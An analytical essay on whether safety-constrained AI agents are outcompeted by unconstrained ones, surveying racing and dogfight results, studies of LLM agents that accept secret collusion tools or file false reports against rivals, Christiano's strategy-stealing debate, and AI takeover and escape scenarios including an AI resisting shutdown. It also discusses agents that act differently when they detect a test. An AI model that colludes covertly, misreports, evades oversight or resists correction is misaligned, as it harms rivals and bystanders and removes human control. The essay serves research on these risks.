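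In July 2021, four Sophy agents lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the agent's neural network, adjusted its inputs and rewards while keeping the collision penalties, and trained it against a better mix of opponents. In October, Sophy won a rematch by 104 points to 52.

But that deficit wasn't necessarily due to the rules. The human drivers had to follow the same etiquette, and a rule that weakens both sides equally gives neither an advantage. The races against the champions didn't include a copy of Sophy trained without collision penalties, so we can't tell from them how often ramming would have won, or whether more training would have closed the gap. They do show that an agent can learn a loosely defined rule and still beat the best humans.

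In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. An AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights, often by firing while the two aircraft flew towards each other. Air Force training rules forbid such head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so the pilot had spent years practising under a rule that didn't bind the agent. The agent also had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, so the ban can't explain the whole result.

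DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The first flights took place in December 2022, and in September 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents now had to follow the training rules. Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, which gives some idea of the work needed to fly safely. That effort went into building the system and is separate from any disadvantage of obeying rules during a fight. Officials did not disclose who won the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 5–0 advantage remained.

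### Secret alliances

An agent may also break rules by getting help that its rivals don't know about. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a private communication channel or a secret strategic hint to share with one partner. The offer described each tool as unfair to the other players, and either partner could refuse. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time.

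The researchers measured how much collusion helped in games between four small open-weight models. In the bluffing game Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and make claims about them, which the next player can challenge. With the secret channel, the colluders' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often, but they challenged others on 30.7 percent of turns, down from 97.6 percent. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge the partner, and four-fifths revealed which cards the sender held. An honest player could make up only part of this disadvantage with more compute, because thinking longer doesn't reveal anyone's cards.

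In the second game, Cleanup, players harvest apples but must also clean a shared river so more will grow. They can freeze one another for a few steps. After the alliances formed, the other players almost stopped earning points, while the colluders kept scoring.

No one outside an alliance learned of it, so there was no chance of punishment, but warnings still had some effect. When the offer came with an ethical warning, acceptance fell to between 0 and 16 percent among the larger models. Adding a threat of disqualification or lost points reduced acceptance further for most of the small models that still accepted. Mistral-7B's use of the channel, for example, fell from 81 to 42 percent. But Mixtral, a larger model, went from never accepting the hint to accepting it about half the time when the warning mentioned penalties.

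The two models that refused the original offer, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the same tools in 49 to 100 percent of cases when the offer was worded neutrally. A rule that depends on someone labelling a tool as unfair gives little protection, since an adversary would leave the label out. Refusals in a test may therefore overstate an agent's restraint in a contest.

### When cheats use the enforcement system

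Punishing cheats requires someone to identify them, and cheats can interfere with that. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents were well behaved. The other half either had instructions to win at all costs or came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the contests. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and removed agents earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

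In the simplest version, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. The badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the marketing and chatbot contests, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishing contest, most of the badly trained agents' reports were accurate, probably because removing a rival that was overfishing left more fish for everyone else.

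False reports change the enforcement condition. If an obedient agent also faces a probability f of punishment, it loses fL on average, so cheating pays whenever

g > (q − f)L.

Suppose the penalty is $1,000 and the system punishes 50 percent of cheats but also 45 percent of honest agents. Cheating then raises an agent's expected penalty by only $50. If the system punishes both groups equally often, no penalty can deter cheating, and honest agents have an extra disadvantage because they don't file false reports themselves.

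Ye and Steinhardt then tested ways to make the system more accurate. Having a small AI model check each report helped in every setting. Removing agents whose reports failed the check worked very well against some cheats, but also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The most reliable method kept a reputation score for each reporter and lowered it by more for each successive false report:

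reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + n)).

Here v is the number of accurate reports, n is the number of false ones and k sets how severe the penalty is. A new agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. If k is 3, one false report lowers it to 0.33 and a third lowers it to about 0.10. The agent then needs 17 accurate reports to get back to 0.5. The system investigates an agent only when the combined reputation of those reporting it reaches 0.67, so it eventually ignores habitual liars.

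This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of contest and type of cheating. Even in its worst case, it separated rule-breakers from well-behaved agents 1.77 times as well as random removal would have. The study measured removals, not earnings, so it doesn't show whether the method made honesty more profitable than cheating.

### What repeated dealings add

An agent caught cheating may also lose future business. If it loses business worth V on top of the formal penalty L, cheating is profitable only if the gain g exceeds q(L + V), where q is the probability of being caught. The threat of lost business can protect honest agents even where no authority imposes fines.

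In the vending example, the agent that undercut the agreed price gained about $38 a day. If its rivals take two days to notice, it gains about $76. If they then start a price war that wipes out everyone's profits for the rest of the year, the agent loses $19.50 for each remaining day, so undercutting pays only if fewer than four days remain. If they end the price war after three days, the agent loses only $58.50, and undercutting pays at any time of year. Reputation therefore deters cheating best when partners notice it quickly, remember it for a long time and expect to keep dealing with each other. None of these conditions held for the bargaining agents, because each negotiation was a one-off.

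A fixed end date weakens reputation further. On the last day of the simulated year, an agent has no future profits to lose by cheating. If its rivals expect it to cheat that day, they have less reason to keep the agreement the day before, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier day.

Repeated dealings also protect only those who can retaliate. An agent that keeps its promises to a price cartel has a good reputation with its partners while its customers overpay. Safety constraints exist largely to protect people like those customers, or like the dental practice whose server the hospital's attacker hijacked. The practice can't threaten to stop doing business with the attacker, so the attacker has no reputational reason to spare it.

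### Adversaries with nothing to lose

The enforcement condition is weakest when L is small for the adversary, whatever penalty the law sets. A fine can't take more than an agent has, and a ban has little effect on an agent that can return under a new name. Suppose the hospital's attacker can sell the patient records for $50,000, and investigators can take away only a server that costs $200 to replace. The attack is profitable even if they trace it every time. To deter it, they would need to impose a loss of $50,000 if they always caught the attacker, or $500,000 if they caught it one time in ten.

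Arrest might be a large enough penalty for a human criminal. But an AI system that has escaped human control may have no owner to arrest, and if it runs as a thousand copies, deleting one removes very little. In *MemeEconomy*, every agent pursued karma, could lose it, and couldn't leave the platform. Its result therefore applies better to competing companies than to escaped AI systems.

Safety rules cause only part of the resulting disadvantage. A company whose agent had no such rules would still face fines, lawsuits and lost customers, so many of the attacker's tactics would be unprofitable for it. Removing the agent's safety rules would help only where those penalties are too weak to deter the company. Against an opponent that nobody can punish, the hospital has to reduce g instead, for example by encrypting the records so that stolen copies are worth little, or by keeping backups so that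 it has no reason to pay a ransom.

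## Whether aligned AI would lose to unaligned AI in the long run

An AI system that nobody can punish could, if it stayed free, gather money, machines and allies for decades while competing with AI systems that serve people. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), contains an early version of the worry that such a system would win. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the worst case was a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because it would leave no time to correct mistakes. The survey points out that a slow transition might be just as bad, because many AI systems would then compete and those "least burdened" with goals such as respecting human values could prevail. It adds that an unrestricted system is more useful to its owner, so owners in fast, high-stakes fields such as finance and war would have reason to remove restrictions.

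The survey doesn't estimate how heavy the burden would be. A few years later, Paul Christiano argued that it might be close to nothing.

### A majority that matches a minority

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, each group has a strategy that would gain it about as much. If this holds, the AI and the 99 groups are in equivalent positions, so each should expect the same share of influence, and humans keep 99 percent. The influence also has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

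Christiano credits the symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's model, each player chooses an action, and the actions determine how the players divide a fixed total. The rules treat all players alike, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares. If one coalition is k times as large as its opponent, it can split into k groups that each choose actions the same way the opponent does. By symmetry, the opponent and the k groups all expect the same share, so the opponent can't expect more than 1/(k + 1), which is 1 percent when k is 99.

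The guarantee is weaker when the majority doesn't divide evenly. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picks the more popular colour pays $1, and the others split the money. Two allies who pick different colours always beat a team of three. The three lose $3 in total if they all pick the same colour, and 50 cents in total if they split two and one. When the game is converted to Taylor's fixed total, a team with 60 percent of the players gets only half. Christiano's humans avoid this problem because they divide evenly into 99 groups.

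In other games a majority can do much better than its share. Taylor describes one in which only players who choose the most popular action receive anything. If there are a million possible actions, a majority can secretly agree on one at random, and the minority has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it.

The strategy-stealing assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone copies the AI's moves. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which players take turns placing pieces on a board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

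Real groups still have to find their strategies. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on a group's circumstances, such as its location. For example, an AI that owns a chip factory might do best by expanding it, which doesn't help a group that owns farmland. That group needs an equally good plan for its own situation, and Taylor doesn't know of a general way to derive one from the AI's plan.

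The argument holds even if humans are much less effective than the AI. Suppose influence is proportional to strength and the humans start with 99 percent of resources. If each human group is half as effective as the AI, and so needs twice the resources to match it, the humans still end up with 98 percent of the influence. If they are a tenth as effective, they get 91 percent, and they lose their majority only when they are about a hundredth as effective. A side that started with 60 percent of resources would fall to 43 percent of the influence if it were half as effective. Even a side that started with 99 percent could be defeated if its disadvantage compounded or if it suffered a loss that no amount of resources could prevent.

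### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The table groups them by mechanism and adds what each group would imply for the human side.

| Mechanism | Possible failures | Likely kind of disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| People can't get other agents to serve their aims | AI alignment is difficult; other alignment problems | Finite if alignment is merely expensive, infinite if nobody can do it |
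| Values change | Drift between generations | Gradual loss, even without a rival |
| People have more to lose | Physical fragility; exposure to persuasion; bargaining that favours some values; recklessness | Finite, compounding or infinite, depending on the attack |
| Some values spread or combine more easily | Uneven persuasion; easier coordination | Finite if the advantage is fixed, compounding if it keeps winning converts |
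| People want things besides long-run influence | Other preferences | Finite if they give up a fixed share, compounding if they grow more slowly |
| Our world might be a simulation | Unusual incentives created by the simulation | Unclear |

Christiano considers the difficulty of alignment the most important of these. If every powerful AI aimed to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would make sense only for someone who wanted paperclips. Value drift has mattered most historically, but he worries less about it, partly because each generation's own values came from a similar process.

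AI systems whose goals are simple enough to write down might coordinate more easily, since they could agree on an exact compromise and act as a single agent. Christiano thinks people have adequate substitutes, such as pooling their resources and holding a lottery for control of them.

A failure acts as a safety constraint when the human side could copy a strategy but refuses to because of the harm it would cause.

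### People who can be killed or persuaded

An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, both because they want to live and because it needs them to decide what they want. A paperclip-maximising AI has no such obligation, so it could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on complicated infrastructure. In an extreme case, people might go into some form of storage and return when the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this could work, but that most people would hate it and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

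If protection is possible, it may take up a smaller share of resources as the economy grows, like the fixed cost of the safety monitor in the earlier example. But the protection has to be ready before the attack, because having more resources won't help the human side if a plague kills everyone first.

Persuasion can do similar damage without physically hurting anyone. If an AI pursues whatever its owner wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano considers this easier than protecting people from physical attack, but doubts that they would accept the isolation.

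This loss can compound. If an unaligned AI wins over the owners of 1 percent of the human side's remaining resources each year, after 50 years it will have taken about 40 percent of what the human side started with. Extra computing power could help if the owners used it early to detect manipulation, but it would not help much once they were directing it towards the opponent's goals.

### Threats, gambles and scruples

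A threat can give a small side more bargaining power than its resources suggest. Suppose an AI with 1 percent of resources threatens to destroy everything, and humans think there is a 10 percent chance it would follow through. If they care only about the expected amount they keep, they would give up almost 10 percent of what they own to remove the danger. Becoming richer wouldn't solve the problem, because they would also have more to lose. They could make the same threat in return, but carrying it out would destroy what they were trying to protect, and the AI might not believe them.

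One response is to refuse all such demands. If the AI knows that the humans will never give in, it gains nothing from making the threat. But the refusal has to be credible, and it doesn't help against an AI that would carry out the threat anyway.

Recklessness creates a similar difference without any bargaining. Suppose a new weapon has a 10 percent chance of giving its user control of everything and a 90 percent chance of destroying everything. An AI that controls 1 percent of resources and cares only about its expected share would increase that share tenfold by using the weapon. For humans acting together with the other 99 percent, using it would be a disaster. A single human group could take the same gamble and improve its own expected share just as much, but only by risking everyone else's lives. Having more resources helps the humans only if they can use them to stop the AI from gambling.

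People may also have scruples about how they gain resources. An AI that cared only about the future could expand more ruthlessly than people would, for example by exploiting workers or seizing land. The effect depends on whether those scruples reduce people's resources by a fixed share or slow the growth of those resources. If the human side grew at 8 percent a year and its rival at 10 percent, as in the earlier compounding example, a human side that started with 99 times its rival's resources would keep its lead for about 250 years.

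Ordinary spending raises the same question. If the AI devotes everything to long-run influence and people devote only a tenth of their resources to it, the AI's share rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, because the resources people set aside for the long run can grow as fast as the AI's. Wei Dai, a critic of several of Christiano's proposals, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value, because they might have saved far more if they had understood their own values better. Christiano shares some of this concern, and also worries that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed wise at the time.

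### Stopping a minority without copying it

A majority doesn't have to match every strategy a minority uses, just as police don't need to commit burglaries to catch burglars. Christiano argues that humans with 99 percent of resources could coordinate to shut down unaligned AI systems. If they can stop an AI from making a plague, they don't need a morally acceptable equivalent.

This reply is strong if the majority knows that the AI exists, agrees to act and can reach it in time. But an AI with 1 percent of resources has good reason to hide while it is weak. Critics of the assumption have argued that such an AI could kill everyone before they knew they had an opponent. The other 99 percent of resources would then not protect people unless they had already spent some of it on detection or defence.

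Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed proposals for safe AI systems to police unsafe ones and found that policing could protect against a few systems going wrong, but not against a flaw shared by most of them. Even a network a hundred times more intelligent than one of humans alone might meet a more sophisticated AI that it couldn't stop. Policing can also bring its own safety constraints. For example, a rule against searching private computers without a warrant protects innocent people but gives a hidden AI more time.

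### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Wei Dai also objected that the assumption might conflict with corrigibility, a property that makes AI safe. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and in Christiano's proposals it also respects what its user wants in the short term. But an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's deeper goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AI could exploit those mistakes. An especially serious one would be failing to understand a complicated strategy, because people then couldn't approve a matching one.

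Suppose a user tells an AI to keep all its money in a savings account while a rival invests in robot factories. If the AI obeyed, it would fall further behind each year, even if it could have invested just as well and aligning it had required no extra resources.

Christiano answered that a short-term preference can be broader than an instruction to start a car company. A user might want the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. More broadly, the user might ask it to acquire flexible influence. The AI could then choose the strategy itself.

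Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug without causing new problems. Dai suspected that Christiano used the narrow meaning when arguing that the AI would be safe and the broad one when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the narrow systems were only components used in training. The deployed AI, he said, would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgement of which resources were useful would reflect everything that unaligned AIs knew. He said the deployed AI would also serve the preferences people would have after careful reflection, including their preference to remain in control.

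This answer makes the AI more competitive but gives the user less direct control. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, and then resist the user's attempt to switch it off. Christiano thought that if a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, it should be right on average. Relying on that judgment requires more confidence in the AI than relying on an off switch that always works.

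The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on what people must approve. If they must understand every strategy, the multiple is infinite in any contest that only an incomprehensible strategy can win. If other AI systems help them evaluate strategies they can't fully follow, the multiple may be finite, reflecting the extra computing power and time the evaluation takes. If they approve only a broad aim, the multiple may be close to 1. Wei Dai's objection is strongest against the strictest kind of approval, and Christiano's reply doesn't show that the looser kinds would be safe.

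### Values that make an agent less competitive

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of alignment tax in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* The first is the disadvantage of having to direct an AI at good values. The second comes from the values themselves, such as a refusal to lie or steal. This resembles the earlier distinction between the disadvantage of having to make an agent safe and that of obeying a constraint during a contest, but Carlsmith's second kind covers everything the agent values, not only its rules.

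Carlsmith also distinguishes the disadvantage of having good values from wasteful competition that hurts everyone. In an arms race, both countries might prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement could help them both. But an agreement can't solve the problem if one side enjoys building weapons for their own sake.

The talk's main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even a paperclip-maximising AI would hesitate to do that, since it needs the matter to make paperclips. An AI working for people would also have to give up its intended use of the galaxy to copy the locusts.

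The value of being 1 percent faster depends on how the two sides expand and how fast they can already travel. If both start from the same place and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, the locusts would take nearly every galaxy that both sides were racing for. If the two sides expanded through separate regions, the locusts would cover only about 3 percent more space, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If both could already travel at close to the speed of light, burning more fuel would gain either side very little.

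Locusts might also attack galaxies that others had settled. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident other people are about whether defence has the advantage. The 80 percent is only a judgement, because there is no evidence from space warfare. A defensive advantage would also protect locusts wherever they arrived first.

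The same comment describes two other dangers. People who take time to reflect before launching space probes might lose a race to those who don't. And if vacuum decay is possible, an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of space, which would spread at close to the speed of light. An advantage in resources would protect people from it only if they could prevent anyone from triggering it.

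Carlsmith also gives more ordinary examples. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent would refuse to cause. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can save the resources that others spend on preventing value drift. Careless agents might have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards. Most of these would leave the less constrained agent with a finite multiple of the other's resources if the burden stayed fixed, but the gap would compound if the burden slowed growth or if each victory made the next one easier.

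In answering questions, Carlsmith acknowledged an important limit to the argument. An agent's real rivals may not have the values that would give them an advantage over it, even if such rivals are easy to imagine. A bad value system could have its own prohibitions, or its own vulnerable creatures to protect. There may also be no single ranking of competitiveness. Carlsmith's example was that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A good agent might therefore avoid the contests where its constraints hinder it most, if it has any choice.

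Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably require restricting competition from locust-like agents. People might ban creating such agents, or limit space colonisation and military growth. These controls could themselves lead to stagnation or dictatorship. They would also have to work before the agents became powerful, because an agreement could offer such agents little that they want.

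### Defenders that nobody trusts to act

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even very powerful good AGIs could fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. The reasons include an advantage for attackers, limited resources and people's reluctance to trust the good AGIs. Defenders might also need to prevent bad AGIs from being created, because it could be too late to stop them afterwards.

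Only some of this disadvantage comes from safety constraints, because an attacker also has an advantage over a defender simply by being the one attacking. People's reluctance to trust an AGI becomes a safety constraint when they limit what it may do. Suppose a defending AGI finds copies of a rogue one on private computers in forty countries. It could break into all of them and delete the copies, but the people in charge refuse to let it do so on its own judgement. Giving it a thousand times as much compute might improve its plan, but wouldn't get it permission to act.

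Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, and considers more drastic options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or build an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe. They could also rely on friendly AGIs that aren't corrigible, which could act without waiting for permission but might be impossible to correct if something went wrong. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to take such measures, partly because mistakes could be disastrous.

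If the attacker's advantage in Byrnes's argument is a fixed ratio, a large enough group of good AGIs could overcome it. But if people withhold permission for the only action that would work, or if a single successful attack ends the contest, the argument implies a loss that extra resources can't prevent. The argument is much stronger if that kind of attack exists.

### Whether defenders can be a few months behind

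In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the next few years of AI. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He asked what would happen if both sides had advanced AI.

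For biological attacks, Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce the spread of disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, they would reduce spread 18-fold, near the top of the 10- to 20-fold range that Buterin gives. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing. A 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread. Buterin's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on a reduction near the top of the range, and an engineered disease might be harder to contain.

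The essay makes a similar case for computer security and for resisting persuasion. Developers could use AI to find bugs before releasing their code, and individuals could have their own AI check messages for manipulation. A person facing a very intelligent persuader would then have the help of a slightly less intelligent adviser. Buterin prefers defenses like these, which "armor the sheep", to hunting down every attacker. They don't need to guarantee victory, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position.

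Buterin attaches three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control all the organisations responsible for physical security, be able to hack every defence at once, or control public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He also concedes that defence is unrealistic if one side gets far ahead. In effect, he expects a finite multiple as long as other AI systems keep up reasonably well.

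Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with parts of the essay, including its warning against building a single dominant AI. The main disagreement is about how closely defenders would have to follow the leading AI. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the leader could think of an attack they hadn't considered or sabotage their defences. The outlook would be better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but Kokotajlo expects the alignment tax to delay a careful company by more than that.

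Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, replied that six months seemed manageable because an AI takeover would need factories, robots and other physical infrastructure that take years to build, which would give defenders time to catch up. This argument applies better to a slow military build-up than to malicious software that can spread in hours.

The extra compute needed to make up for a lag depends on the speed of progress, as it does for attackers who use older models. If the compute needed for a given result halved every month, followers three months behind would need eight times the leader's compute, and followers six months behind would need 64 times.

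The gap can also widen while the lag stays the same. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin explained that exponential growth preserves the ratio between two AIs' power, while faster-than-exponential growth increases the leader's advantage. Suppose an AI's power doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then 3, and so on, and a second AI follows the same path six months behind. After 18 months, the leader is twice as powerful. Just over five months later, it is nearly nine times as powerful. The growth would eventually slow down, but the leader might have won by then.

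Other critics doubted that anyone would build the defences. Yudkowsky asked why nobody already had an AI that could talk people out of delusions that AI had encouraged. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that in the scenario the best AIs, which are allied with one another, would supply the defensive technology and could fail to invent the important parts or deliberately make them weak.

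Davidson suggested that people could detect an AI neglecting important defensive projects by asking human experts for promising projects and comparing their list with the AI's. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would probably disagree about whether its choices were suspicious. If Kokotajlo is right, giving this AI more resources for defence would not help, because it would control how they were used. With a trustworthy rival AI, some finite multiple of the attacker's resources could again be enough for defence.

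Having several AI companies doesn't guarantee such a rival. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, argued that if all the leading AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate against people and divide what they gained. Someone replied that one of them might prefer to side with humanity in return for, say, 80 percent of the future's resources. Others doubted that people could verify such a deal or enforce it against a superintelligence. The deal might save people's lives but leave them only a fifth of the resources, far below the 99 percent in Christiano's argument.

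## Which experiments could measure the gap

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how many months a defender can safely lag behind. Neither can cite a measured resource multiple, because none of the contests described so far produced one. But an experimenter could measure the multiple for today's agents and repeat the measurement as budgets and models grow to see whether it shrinks.

### A contest between matched agents

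Suppose two copies of one model have the same tools and instructions, except that one is forbidden to damage bystanders' machines. They compete on a practice network that includes such machines, and they swap roles so that each attacks and defends equally often. The unconstrained agent also plays against a copy of itself, to measure how hard each role is without the rule. With equal budgets, the results might look like this.

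| Defender | Attacker | Defender's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Unconstrained | 40% |
| Constrained | Unconstrained | 25% |
| Unconstrained | Constrained | 50% |

Without the rule, the defender wins 40 percent of matches, so defending is the harder role. The rule halves a defender's odds of winning, from 2 to 3 to 1 to 3, but reduces an attacker's odds by only a third. Averaged over both roles, the constrained agent wins 37.5 percent of its matches.

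The experimenter then raises the constrained agent's budget in steps until it wins half its matches. If strength is proportional to resources, this happens at about 1.7 times the opponent's budget. A hospital always defends, so a different figure from the same data applies to it. Its constrained defender would need twice the attacker's budget to win 40 percent of matches, as an unconstrained defender does, and three times the attacker's budget to win half. The rule accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the difference between attacking and defending.

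Repeating the experiment with ten and a hundred times the opponent's original budget would show whether the multiple depends on scale. The range needs to be wide because models can keep improving even at very large budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a set of hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving at that limit. On a software engineering test, raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. Where extra budget helps so little, even a mild constraint could have an enormous multiple. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually get more out of large budgets, so they recommend comparing generations at the same budget.

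An experiment to measure the gap has to run the same model with different token budgets. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten agents used between 8.8 and 58.1 million tokens per run on hacking challenges, and those that used more did not reliably do better. Because the agents also differed in skill, this comparison can't show how any one of them would do with more tokens.

Kassianik and colleagues varied budgets on fixed tasks without new runs for some of their comparisons. They took completed runs and counted a success only if the agent had reached it within a lower spending limit. This doesn't work for contests, which need separate matches at each budget because an opponent would have played differently against an agent that ran out of money early.

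### What to control for

The multiple for a defender bound by three rules combines their effects, so a developer who wants to reduce it also needs to know which rule matters most. Lifting one rule at a time shows this only in part, because rules can overlap. If the hospital lifts the ban on wiping bystanders' servers but wiping still needs an approval that comes too late, the ban will seem to make no difference, even though it would matter if approvals were faster. Also testing each rule on its own reveals such overlaps. Testing every combination of three rules takes eight versions of the agent.

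Safety training can reduce a model's general capability, and obeying a rule during play can add a separate disadvantage. Testing on a network with no bystanders would help separate the two effects. The rule excludes nothing there, so any gap between the safety-trained model and the same model without safety training comes from the training. If the gap grows when bystanders' machines are added, the increase comes from obeying the rule. As a check, software could block the forbidden actions for the model without safety training, so that it follows the rule without losing any capability to training.

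*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the loss from safety training as the drop in a model's reasoning performance relative to the same model before that training. The size of the drop depends heavily on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard training on safety examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores, while a different method preserved them. In one comparison, the different method also led to fewer harmful answers, 4.8 percent against 17.1 percent with standard training. A contest with a model trained the standard way would therefore overstate how much performance a model must lose to become safe.

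An agent may also lose because it never learned the best permitted moves. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on safety, on helpfulness or on both, in various orders. None found strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained some. The constrained learner in Silva's network simulation, which scored worse than doing nothing, had a similar problem. Experimenters could check for this by having skilled people play under the same rules. If these players do much better than the agent, part of the gap comes from poor training and may close.

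The result depends on the opponent as much as on the agent. A naive opponent has never encountered the constraint, while an adaptive one has practised against the constrained agent. The unconstrained agent should also face an opponent that has practised against it, since any agent does worse against someone who has studied it. Both sides need equal time to adapt, in alternating rounds like those of *RvB* (2026), where most attacks became harder as the defender learned from earlier ones. A few rounds may not be enough, because in Hsain and Almuhammadi's simulation the restricted attacker did better than the unrestricted one for more than half of training before falling behind.

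Experiments need to score winning and harm to third parties separately. If an agent lost points for each bystander's machine it damaged, the unconstrained agent could win a contest but be scored as the loser, which would hide the constrained agent's disadvantage. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues for recording separately whether an agent did its task, stayed within its authority and resisted hostile control.

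The score should also count only what the agent itself did. *ACEA* (2026), a system that tests attacking and defending models against each other, reports a thirty-round run in which a minimal defence scored 100 percent without blocking anything, because the model it was protecting refused all thirty attacks on its own.

Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. An unconstrained agent that suspects one might spare bystanders it would otherwise harm, so the experiment would understate the disadvantage the rule creates. A safety-trained agent might become more cautious than usual, so the experiment would overstate it. The experimenter can run the same matches with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and compare the multiples. If the multiples are the same, the signs probably don't matter, although the agents may have recognised the test in both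 versions. This problem affects rules enforced by software less, because they bind an agent whether or not it suspects a test.

### How many matches it takes

To distinguish a true win rate of p from 50 percent, the number of independent matches needed is roughly

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the agents are equal, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The required n is about 4,900 for a win rate of 52 percent, 780 for 55 percent and 190 for 60 percent.

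Most existing contests are much smaller. The study of identical Claude agents had 23 matches, enough to reliably detect only a win rate of around 80 percent. *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses AI agents to balance the rules of strategy games, has a better design than most. Three people played both factions against two sizes of opponent, in random order and without knowing which opponent they faced. But one faction won 45 percent of the 60 games against the smaller opponent, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 58 percent.

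Larger experiments are affordable. The Claude matches cost about $8.40 each, so 780 of them would cost around $6,600. A full study with several rules, budgets and model generations might need a hundred times as many. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports more than 18,000 battles between 22 attacking and 21 defending systems on two days in April 2026, so tens of thousands of matches are feasible if each is short.

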